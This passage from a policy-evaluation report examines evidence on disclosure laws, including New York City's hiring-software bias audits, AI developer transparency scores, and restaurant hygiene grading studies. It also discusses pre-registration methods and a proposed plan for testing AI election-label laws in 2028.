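A company might also change before anyone else reads its audit, for instance if an employer learns from the audit that its software favours men. Evidence that nobody else reads the audits would therefore weaken the claim without refuting it.

### What employers publish in New York City

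In a bias audit under Local Law 144, the auditor mainly calculates the share of each group that the software selects and divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

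In autumn 2023, a few months after the city began enforcing the law, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, report that the search and a follow-up survey turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Even among the 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time, only 5% had an audit report.

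These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. It covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes them, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document:

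- The employer doesn't use such software.
- It uses the software but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its software.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit and has chosen not to publish it.
- It sends notices to candidates by email or post.
- It has published the document where people can't easily find it.

An outsider can't tell which of the missing reports are breaches. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, but 9% if 200 did. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

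Requiring every employer to declare whether it uses covered software would be a small change to the law, and it would make the claim "employers comply" much easier to test. A missing declaration would be a clear breach, and officials could check a sample of the declarations.

City officials have more power than students to find out, but they used little of it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Some companies may have had more than one of these problems, and nobody has confirmed that each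 problem broke the law.

The department mostly waited for complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are complying. DLA Piper notes that the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Researchers could repeat the 2023 search once enforcement has improved. A large rise in published reports would support the explanation that the law had failed for lack of enforcement.

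### What the published audits measure

Even a complete set of reports would be useful only if the reports measured bias well. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports covered 116 audits of particular tools and jobs.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues found that only 9 of 386 ratios (2.3%) were that low, but both findings could be true. Their ratios came from 13 reports, an average of 30 each. If 2.3% of ratios were low and they fell at random, about half of all reports that size would contain at least one. People quoting either figure should say whether they are counting ratios or audits.

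Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left those people out. Suppose another 20 applicants in the example above did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, its selection rate for women would be 40/120 and the impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If it selected all 20, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published ratios and found that 70% could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the missing people belonged to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the figure was 28%.

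Other audits contain little information about the employer that published them. The law allows employers to pool their data with data from other companies that use the same software, so an audit may include few or none of the employer's own applicants. It also lets them use test data when there are too few real applicants. One auditor produced the test scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group on average, so such an audit would make almost any tool look fair.

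The reports are also a poor record of change over time. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 version for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires annual audits. Some companies had replaced the earlier report with the new one at the same web address. Anyone who wants to test whether impact ratios improve under the law has to save each report when it appears.

### What AI developers publish

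The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The questions cover topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the finished model. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. In December 2025, IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

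The rise and the fall are both hard to interpret. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit information, and some disclosed things they had not published before. For 2025, they revised the questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Adding low-scoring companies can lower the average on its own. If ten companies average 50 and three newcomers average 20, the overall average is about 43, even though none of the ten has become more secretive. A fair comparison would apply the same questions to the same companies each year.

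The index measures what developers disclose, not how safe their models are. A developer could earn a point for describing a dangerous flaw and lose one for not disclosing an excellent safeguard. Researchers could check whether developers with high scores also do better in independent safety tests, but a strong correlation might only mean that careful companies both publish more and build safer models.

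The documents that developers publish under SB 53, such as the framework Anthropic released in December 2025, are evidence for the first link, as are the scores for kept promises discussed earlier. The incident reports are confidential, and the state's first summary of them is not due until January 2027 and will not identify the companies involved. The summary may also leave out important incidents, since the law did not cover the hack involving OpenAI that Pho reported.

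In February 2026 The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had assessed the Seoul promises, used OpenAI's published framework to accuse the company of breaking SB 53. It argued that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework required for models with strong hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the requirement applied only to models that can also work on their own for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. Without a published framework, the group would have had nothing to compare the release with. But the accusation alone doesn't show that OpenAI changed any safeguard.

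### Who reads disclosures, and what they do next

For Local Law 144, the second link looks weak. The students often failed to find a document within half an hour, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. Many of the documents they took for bias audits were something else, such as diversity statements or financial audits. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the genuine reports contained enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply.

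In the one example of a company changing its conduct, an employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses hiring software elsewhere but avoids it for jobs in New York City because of the law. This may not reduce discrimination, because the people who now read the applications may be more biased than the software, and no law requires the employer to audit their decisions.

Disclosure has had clearer effects on restaurants. *Digitizing Disclosure* tested the effect of displaying San Francisco's official hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to receive a second.

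Diners' response to hygiene scores is weak evidence of how people will respond to AI disclosures. Diners saw a simple score while choosing where to eat, and they had many alternatives. A job seeker has to search for a table of impact ratios and may have no other offer. People who use a chatbot rarely read its developer's safety framework, so the readers who matter are more likely to be journalists, researchers, business customers and insurers.

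### Did restaurant grades reduce illness?

No AI study has measured whether disclosure reduces harm, so the best-known test of the last link comes from restaurants. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with a letter grade after each health inspection, and most of its cities soon made restaurants display the card. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found evidence for several links in the chain: inspection scores rose by about 5%, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

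For the hospital result, they compared Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. They also used admissions for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a comparison, since hygiene grades should not affect those. The finding became influential. Nearly 30 places around the world have adopted restaurant grades since 2003. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates it examined.

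When Ho and colleagues were planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they intended to use hospital admissions as the main outcome. But they found that admissions varied so much from year to year that the trial would probably have missed even a 20% fall. To find out why the effect had been so visible in Los Angeles, they extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009.

The longer record includes one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which came mainly from contaminated eggs and peaked in Southern California around 1994, just before the original data began. Cases then fell steeply in Los Angeles, but they also fell in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

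| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading begins in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's model to the other counties of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy in those years: San Diego and Riverside had graded restaurants for decades, and the rest had no grades. The model should therefore have found no effect, but it estimated falls of 24% where it treated display as compulsory and 27% where it treated display as voluntary. For Los Angeles, the estimates from the same data were 27% and 24%, respectively.

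The original model also wrongly assumed that outside Los Angeles, admissions for food-related illness and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend. One fell while the other rose. The table shows the changes in Southern California after 1998 on a logarithmic scale, where −0.19 means a fall of about 17%.

| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-related illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
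| Other digestive disorders | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

The effect of grading should be the first difference minus the second, which is about 0.01, almost zero. But the flawed model uses a single trend of −0.05 for the rest of Southern California, the average of −0.19 for food-related illness and 0.09 for other disorders. Los Angeles then seems to have done much better than its neighbours on food-related illness and much worse on other disorders. Subtracting one difference from the other gives an apparent effect of −0.28, a fall of about 24%, although the trends in the two areas were similar.

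When the comparison is all of California, correcting this flaw lowers the estimated reduction under compulsory grades to about 18%, which is still statistically significant. When Ho and colleagues also add campylobacter, a common food-borne infection that the original study left out, the estimate shrinks to about 10% and is no longer significant. So the outbreak, as well as the flaw in the model, contributed to the original estimate.

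### The spillover defence

Jin and Leslie defended their conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply* (2019). They found that admissions in Los Angeles still fell clearly relative to central and Northern California, but not relative to the rest of Southern California. One possible explanation, they suggested, is that grades in Los Angeles also improved hygiene in nearby counties. Restaurant chains, for example, may have cleaned up all their kitchens in the region.

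If they are right, the placebo test proves little, because the grades affected the placebo counties too. A placebo test works only if the measure could not have reached the placebo group.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, give several reasons to doubt the spillover explanation:

- Illness had been falling since 1994, four years before the grades.
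- A spillover should appear first and most strongly in Los Angeles, then spread. The model finds an equally large effect across Southern California within the first three months, when inspectors had not yet visited many of the restaurants.
- Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, so few people in its outer counties would have eaten regularly in Los Angeles.
- A spillover would also undermine the original study, which relied partly on comparisons between neighbouring areas.

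They also added 1993 and 1994 to Jin and Leslie's check on earlier trends. With those two years included, the trend in Los Angeles before the grades clearly differed from the trend in Northern California, so Northern California was a poor comparison. Only the rest of Southern California passed the check.

The outbreak is a much better explanation for the decline, mainly because the decline began in 1994, four years before the policy was introduced. The corrected Los Angeles data no longer support the claim that grades reduced food-related admissions by 20%, but they don't rule it out either. Ho and colleagues compared admissions with those in the rest of Southern California for 1995 to 1999, and estimated an effect of −0.04 for compulsory grades, with a standard error of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 17%, so it just includes the 20% fall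 originally claimed.

The county passed the law a month after a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, so even a real improvement in 1998 could have come from the broadcast and the public anger that followed rather than the law.

### The Seattle trial

The trial took place in 2017 in King County, which includes Seattle. Politicians wanted grades throughout the county that year, so no area could go without them permanently. Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020), in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, describe how they instead randomised the order in which areas received grades, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. They divided most of the county into four areas with similar histories of illness and used a lottery to decide which area would start in each quarter of the year. Areas still waiting for grades served as the comparison.

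The researchers could not randomise individual restaurants, because doctors rarely know which meal made someone ill. Between 2011 and 2016, laboratory tests linked only 21 of 3,280 complaints to a particular restaurant. Instead of hospital admissions, the researchers counted illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law, which are about 8.5 times as common. With this outcome, the trial had about 85% power to detect a 20% fall in illnesses.

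The usual statistical methods are unreliable with only four areas. In simulations with no real effect, a standard test gave a false alarm 25% of the time instead of 5%. Handan-Nader and colleagues avoided this by comparing the actual result with what they would have found under each of the 120 rollouts the lottery could have chosen.

Reported illnesses rose with grading by 14% of the earlier average, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 41%. Unlike the Los Angeles data, this result counts clearly against a 20% benefit, at least in the first year. A smaller benefit remains possible, as does a larger one in a county with a different system. King County based its grades on four inspections and used descriptions such as "Good" and "Okay" instead of letters.

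The trial also tested an earlier step, whether grading made restaurants cleaner. Specially trained inspectors visited restaurants without giving grades or reporting to the owners, and found no clear change in hygiene. Meanwhile, the county's own inspectors recorded fewer of the serious violations that count towards a grade, but about as many minor ones as before. They probably became more lenient once a violation could lower a restaurant's grade. Official inspection records alone would therefore have made grading look successful. The higher inspection scores in Los Angeles may also have come partly from leniency rather than cleaner kitchens.

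### How disclosure could make things worse

**Companies may publish only good results.** Auditors of hiring software said in interviews that many tools, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold, and that some clients paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a bad result. If 90% of those with good results publish them, but only 10% of those with bad results do, the public will see 45 good reports and 5 bad ones, and hiring software will look fair in 90% of cases when the true figure is 50%.

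Employers have a financial reason to withhold a report that reveals bias. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum fine for not publishing is about $547,500 a year, while such a report could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more. Disclosure can be even more selective when it is optional. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) reports that when Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to have their grade posted online, only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade.

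**Companies may avoid learning about a problem.** A developer that must publish the results of every dangerous-capability test can reduce its chance of having to report a bad result by running fewer tests. The requirement would then leave both the company and the public knowing less.

**A published result can falsely reassure people.** Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor's claim that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. An employer who believes such a claim may stop looking for bias.

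**Companies may change whom they serve.** In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for individual heart surgeons and their hospitals. The economist David Dranove and his colleagues concluded in 2003 that these report cards had led doctors and hospitals to select healthier patients for bypass surgery, and that sicker patients had worse outcomes as a result. Invented figures show how a surgeon's record can improve while more people die:

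| | Before report cards | After report cards |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk operations (1% die) | 200 | 200 |
| High-risk operations (10% die) | 100 | 50 |
| Deaths after surgery | 12 | 7 |
| Published death rate | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Deaths among the 50 patients refused surgery (20% die) | 0 | 10 |
| Total deaths | 12 | 17 |

An AI company that has to publish its incident rate could lower that rate by refusing to serve hospitals, where errors are most dangerous. The hospitals might then buy a worse product from a company that the rule does not cover. Adjusting the rate for risk helps only if the adjustment accounts for what the company knows about its customers. A safer method is to count harm among everyone who might have used the product, including those the company turned away.

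**Disclosure can also help attackers.** A detailed description of a model's weaknesses is useful to people who want to exploit them. SB 53 lets developers remove sensitive details for this reason, but developers could use the same exception to hide embarrassing ones.

### What a convincing AI test would measure

A good test would measure harm in a way that the disclosure rule does not affect. For hiring, researchers could send employers applications from fictitious candidates that are identical except for names suggesting different races. The difference in reply rates would measure discrimination whether or not the employer had published an audit.

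A city planning a new audit rule could phase it in by lottery, as King County did with restaurant grades. Researchers would compare the reply gap at employers already covered with the gap at those not yet covered. They should also record each earlier step, such as how many people open the audits and how many employers change their software. If discrimination did not fall, these records would show which step had failed.

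Such a study would have to be very large. Researchers would need to compare replies to Black and white applicants at both covered and uncovered employers, which makes four groups. If about 25% of applications receive a reply, detecting a 2-percentage-point reduction in the gap with 80% power takes roughly 7.84 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.75/0.02², or 14,700 applications per group and about 59,000 in all. This is feasible, since Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to large American employers for a study published in 2022. But they found a gap of only about 2 points, so a rule would have to eliminate it entirely to achieve that reduction. Detecting the effect of a rule that halved the gap would require about 235,000 applications. Matching applications within employers would reduce these numbers somewhat.

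Spillovers are another problem, because most employers buy their software from outside vendors. If a vendor fixes its product for employers that must publish an audit, employers still waiting will also benefit, and the comparison will understate the effect. The lottery could assign whole vendors, with all their customers, but Gerchick and colleagues found only 22 vendors in the published audits, so that trial would have much less statistical power.

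Severe accidents involving the most advanced models are too rare to serve as an outcome, but researchers could still test whether publication changes what developers do. Suppose independent testers find 200 minor flaws and report all of them privately to the developers. The testers pick 100 at random and warn the developers that they will publish these after 60 days. They promise to keep the other 100 confidential. On day 60, before publishing anything, they check how many flaws in each group the developers have fixed. This trial would have more than 80% power to detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share fixed. The testers would have to leave out any flaw that could help someone cause serious harm, so the result might not hold for the most dangerous flaws.

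## Pre-registration: fixing the test before seeing the results

Anyone who studies an AI law has to make many choices that the data do not settle. A researcher repeating the study of campaign laws by Gueorguieva and colleagues could count a law from the year it passed or from the date it applied. She could measure AI-made text, images or both, and examine prohibitions, label requirements or both. She could test all candidates, only federal ones, only state ones or only municipal ones. These four choices alone allow 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 analyses, and a reasonable person could defend most of them.

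Results can mislead when a researcher tries several analyses and reports only the one that "worked". This can happen without dishonesty, because someone who expects a law to work will look harder for mistakes after a disappointing result than after a pleasing one. Pre-registration limits this freedom by having researchers publish a time-stamped record of their question and design before they see any results. Readers can then compare what the researchers planned with what they reported.

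### How false positives add up

Suppose a law has no effect, and a researcher tests 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% standard by the number of tests. It keeps the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5%, but makes real effects harder to detect. The last column of the table shows how the correction affects a test that originally had 80% power.

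| Number of tests | Chance of a false positive without correction | Corrected standard | Power after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| 4 | 19% | 1.25% | 62% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 41% |

Outcomes in real studies are usually correlated, so the false-positive problem is somewhat smaller than the table suggests and the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

Of the election study's four main estimates of the laws' effect, only the one for federal candidates was statistically significant. Its p-value, the chance of a result at least this large if the laws did nothing, follows from the published figures:

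- The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.064 to −0.005, so the standard error is 0.059/3.92, or about 0.015.
- The estimate of −0.035 is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.02.
- With four comparisons, the corrected standard is 0.05/4 = 0.0125.

The federal result therefore misses the corrected standard. An interval that allows for the four comparisons runs from about −0.073 to 0.003, which includes zero. The result would also miss the standard for three comparisons, 0.0167, which would apply if the estimate for all candidates were left out because it overlaps with the others.

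If the researchers had publicly named federal candidates as their one main test before collecting the data, no correction would have been necessary and the same 0.02 would have passed, because readers would know that nobody had picked it out of four results. Without that commitment, the paper can be summarized in two different ways. Its abstract reports that candidates in states with these laws do not produce measurably less AI content, while its introduction reports modestly less in federal races.

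### Three levels of commitment

People use "pre-registration" for several practices that bind researchers to very different degrees.

| Practice | What the researchers fix in advance | Who checks it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | The question and the basic design | Usually nobody |
| Pre-analysis plan | Also the exact outcomes, sample, statistical model and decision rule | Usually nobody |
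| Registered report | The same details as a plan | A journal's reviewers, who accept or reject the study before its results exist |

Psychologists generally expect a pre-registration to include an analysis plan, but economists often register a trial without one. Readers therefore need to open the registration to find out how much of the analysis a "pre-registered" study specified in advance.

Registered reports also guard against publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results. The journal accepts the study before the results are known, so researchers don't need a significant finding to get published. In 2021 Anne Scheel and her colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas, which could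 explain some of this gap, but it is too large to ignore. In AI policy, the format would be most useful where a finding of "no effect" would disappoint everyone involved, including the officials who wrote the rule.

### Two opposite stories from one trial

A trial in Sierra Leone shows how much freedom a researcher has without a plan. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) studied an aid programme that gave villages grants of about $4,700 and required them to involve women and young people in decisions. A lottery assigned 118 villages to the programme and 118 to a comparison group. The programme's supporters hoped it would make village institutions more democratic. That goal is about as hard to define as "safer AI", and the researchers ended up measuring 334 outcomes.

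To show the danger, they deliberately picked results that supported opposite conclusions. Each result in the table is statistically significant at the 10% level or better.

| Story | Outcome | Comparison villages | Change with the programme (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme weakened institutions | Voted in the local elections | 85% | −4 |
| | Everybody had an equal say in using a donated tarpaulin | 51% | −11 |
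| | The village could show researchers the tarpaulin | 84% | −12 |
| The programme strengthened institutions | Somebody took minutes at the latest village meeting | 30% | +14 |
| | Respondent belongs to a women's group | 24% | +6 |
| | Respondent agrees that young people can be good leaders | 76% | +4 |

The researchers could have written a persuasive paper from either half of this table. The plan prevented that by assigning every outcome to a hypothesis in advance. For each hypothesis, they put the outcomes on a common scale and averaged them, so a few lucky results could not dominate. The programme clearly improved public services and household finances. One of the institutional hypotheses, on participation in local government, had a p-value of 0.045, but correcting for the 11 hypotheses in the plan raised it to 0.32. The average effect across all the institutional outcomes was close to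 zero, at 0.028 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.012 to 0.068).

Casey and colleagues had also agreed on a list of hypotheses with the programme's managers in 2005, before the programme began. They wanted to prevent anyone from responding to a disappointing result by claiming that the real aim had been different. Researchers evaluating a law on AI audits could do the same by asking its sponsors and critics to sign the list of outcomes before the data arrive.

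Their plan had gaps, which they acknowledged. It listed several statistical models without saying which was the main one. They also filed it while staff were entering the final survey data, and recommend that others file before data collection starts.

### Does registration change what researchers report?

A single trial can show that cherry-picking is possible, but not how often it happens or whether registration reduces it. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of cherry-picking in 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading economics journals. If researchers adjust their analyses until they reach significance, too many results will just pass the 5% threshold and too few will just miss it.

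Registration alone made no clear difference. Among results close to the significance threshold, the share that were statistically significant was only 2 percentage points lower in registered trials than in unregistered ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among registered trials, the share was about 10 points lower in those with a pre-analysis plan than in those without one. Publication bias also seemed weaker in trials with a plan. In those trials, a significant result was an estimated 1.38 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one, compared with 2.09 times in registered trials without a plan.

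Registering a study is not enough, partly because registrations can be vague. Some listed an outcome such as "health outcomes", which leaves a researcher free to choose among dozens of measures later. About a third of the estimates in registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not describe at all.

The evidence in favour of plans is weaker than these figures suggest. Only 44 articles had a plan, and economists who write detailed plans may be more careful in other ways. The difference did not appear at the 10% threshold, or when Brodeur and colleagues compared trials that had plans with unregistered trials. Their analysis of plans was not part of their own plan, and they describe it as exploratory.

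### Why a plan does not make researchers agree

A plan commits a team to one analysis, but another team might have planned a different one. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Every team had to submit its analysis plan before running its models.

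The teams produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not clearly different from zero. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged that these data could not test it in 12. The teams' expertise and their views on immigration did not explain the differences. Breznau and colleagues identified 107 common choices the teams had made, but about 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained.

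Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were not all testing one hypothesis. They could use two main measures of immigration and six measures of policy support, from pensions to housing, and immigration might well affect support for each policy differently. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, in which researchers receive a general hypothesis and data that seem suitable.

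"Does the AI Act reduce innovation?" is at least as vague as the question these teams received, so some disagreement among future studies will come from its wording. Naming one exact outcome would remove that disagreement but not the rest, so a single planned result deserves less confidence than its confidence interval suggests. For an important law, a funder could pay three or four teams to file separate plans for the same outcome. A cheaper option is for one team to run all the reasonable analyses it can think of and publish every result, marking the one it planned.

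Contradictory studies also have political uses. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* points out that opponents of climate regulation have long cited conflicting evidence to argue for delay. Opponents of an AI law could do the same with results that differ only because researchers chose different statistical models.

### Registering a natural experiment

In a randomised trial, the researchers create the data, so they can easily file a plan first. A law produces data whether or not researchers have filed a plan, and many of the records may already be public. Clemens and Strain note that economists have rarely used pre-analysis plans outside experiments.

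The leading exception is David Neumark's study of the American minimum wage, published in 2001. Critics suspected that economists' estimates of job losses depended on who made them, so Neumark committed to a detailed plan for analyzing the 1996 and 1997 increases before the data became available. He concluded that the evidence was most consistent with job losses among younger, less-skilled workers, but warned that the short period of data might hide other effects.

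The method's main drawback is that it can use only data from after the policy change. The economist David Levine, quoted in *Minimum wage impacts from a pre-specified research design* (2005), accepted this limit but argued that the method avoids the "unconscious and conscious biases of the authors, editors and referees". Neumark later used the approach again with Yen in *Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Policies in California and Nationwide*, registering their plan before the release of data covering two years of new increases. They found some evidence of job losses among teenagers nationally, but not among young adults or people who had left high school without a diploma.

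The right approach for an AI law depends on whether the data exist and who has seen them.

Pre-registration is strongest **before the law applies**, because there are no results to look at yet. Researchers who want to study New York's RAISE Act from its first day have until 31 December 2026 to register, and those studying the EU's high-risk duties have until December 2027. They can use earlier data to choose a baseline and estimate how large a study they need.

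**The data exist, but their owner has not released them.** Many official statistics come out on a fixed date, so even a plan filed the day before is convincing. A company or agency that holds the records can also agree to release them only after the researchers have registered their plan.

When the data are already available, researchers can hold part of them back. They might explore a random 30% of the records, write the plan, and then run the planned analysis once on the other 70%. Using only 70% of the data widens the confidence interval by about a fifth. Researchers should split the data by the unit the law covers, such as the state. This method doesn't suit a study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, because only one country was exposed to the ban.

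The team can also write all the code on data in which a colleague has shuffled the labels showing which states have the law. This lets the team find bugs and decide how to treat missing records without seeing the real result. The team then runs the finished code once with the true labels.

A time stamp proves when researchers filed a plan, but not what they had already seen. Brodeur and colleagues say they cannot prove they posted their plan before doing any analysis. An access log kept by whoever holds the data is better evidence, and a plan filed before the data existed is better still. Researchers should also list any published results they have read that use the same records. Someone planning a fourth study of Italian programmers after reading the first three already knows something about what the data show, even if she has never opened them.

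### A plan for the 2028 elections

Researchers could test AI label laws properly using the American elections of 7 November 2028. By the end of 2025, 24 states had no law on AI in elections. Some of them will probably pass one before 2028, and the others can serve as the comparison. The plan below assumes that 20 states will be eligible, that six of them will pass a law, and that 15% of candidates posted unlabelled deceptive AI content in 2026. Before registering the plan, the researchers would replace the 15% with a figure from a pilot study of 2026 posts.

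| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Registration | On a public registry by 31 January 2027 |
| Hypothesis | A state law requiring labels on deceptive AI content reduces the share of candidates who post such content without a label |
| Sample | States that have no law on AI in elections at registration and elect state legislators in both 2026 and 2028. In each, the top two candidates for every seat in the state legislature and Congress who have a public account on X, Facebook or Instagram |
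| Exposed states | Those that pass a label law after registration, if it applies by 8 October 2028 and no court has blocked it |
| Comparison states | Those that have passed no law on AI in elections by election day |
| Main outcome | The percentage of candidates who, in the last 30 days before the election, post at least one unlabelled AI-made image or video of a real person doing or saying something that person never did or said |
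| Measurement | The same version of the detection software flags posts from both years. Two people who do not know the state or year check each flagged post, and a third settles disagreements |
| Model | Each state's 2028 percentage minus its 2026 percentage, then the average change in exposed states minus the average change in comparison states. Every state counts equally |
| Smallest effect of interest | A fall of 6 percentage points, for example from 15% to 9% |
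| Decision rule | The claim gains support if the whole 95% interval is below zero and includes a fall of 6 points or more. It fails if the interval rules out a fall of 6 points. Any other result is inconclusive |
| What would count against the claim | An interval such as −4 to +4, or −5 to −1, since the second shows an effect too small to matter |
| If circumstances change | No verdict if fewer than five states pass a law, or if a national label rule applies before the election |
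| Other analyses | Results by office and by platform, marked as exploratory. They cannot change the verdict |

The plan counts candidates who post unlabelled deceptive content instead of measuring the share of deceptive posts with a label. A law might deter candidates from making such posts at all, and a label rate would not reflect that. The window is 30 days because most existing state laws apply only for a period of 30 to 120 days before the election.

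The calculation behind the 6-point threshold shows why the plan needs three platforms:

- With 200 candidates in a state and a rate near 15%, chance alone moves the state's percentage by about √(0.15 × 0.85/200), or 2.5 points. For the change between two elections, the figure is 3.6 points.
- Allowing another 2 points for real differences between states gives √(3.6² + 2²), or about 4.1 points.
- With six exposed and 14 comparison states, the standard error is 4.1 × √(1/6 + 1/14), or about 2 points.
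- The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 2, or about 5.6 points.

Gueorguieva and colleagues found accounts on X for only 4,246 of their 12,977 candidates, or about 85 per state. With so few candidates, the minimum detectable effect would be about 8 points, more than half the assumed baseline. A study limited to X would probably miss the effect of a law that prevented a third of the deceptive posts.

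If the laws do nothing, this design has roughly an 80% chance of ruling out a 6-point fall, so the test is as fair to critics of the laws as to supporters. However, the states that legislate in 2027 may be those where deceptive content is growing fastest, which would hide a real effect. To check for this, the researchers should compare how the same two groups changed between 2024 and 2026, before any of the new laws, and report a clear difference as a warning. They should also save the 2026 posts now, before any are deleted. Gueorguieva and colleagues had to search an internet archive for campaign websites that candidates had taken down.

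The rule about a national law is needed because Congress already has a proposal for one. In October 2026 Congresswoman Shontel Brown proposed a federal requirement to label AI-altered video and audio of candidates. If it passed in time, the comparison states would be subject to a labeling requirement too.

### Objections to planning ahead

Legislators often amend or delay laws, as they did with the RAISE Act and the EU's high-risk duties. A plan tied to an event, such as "the first day on which a company can be fined", will usually still work after such a change, while one tied to a calendar date will not. For unforeseen changes, Casey and colleagues recommend letting researchers revise the plan if they publicly record what they changed and when. A revision does little harm if it is made before the results arrive, but a later one makes that part of the study exploratory. Exploratory work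 can still be worth publishing if it is labelled as such.

AI models also change during a study. A plan can name one model, which keeps model changes from affecting the comparison but may produce an outdated answer, or it can set a rule for choosing the model, such as "the highest-scoring public model on a named test on the first day of each month". The election plan has the same problem with its detection software, which may detect a smaller share of AI images from 2028 than from 2026, even if the researchers use the same version for both years. The comparison remains fair only if detection gets worse by the same amount in both groups of states, which the researchers can check with their own test images.

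Some researchers worry that plans prevent them from learning anything unexpected. Casey and colleagues found that some measures in their own plan were useless. For example, 98% of comparison villages had met to discuss the tarpaulin, so the programme could hardly raise the figure. They suggest setting a rule in advance for dropping such measures. A plan for studying an AI disclosure law could state that the team will drop any document that more than 95% of companies in the comparison group already publish.

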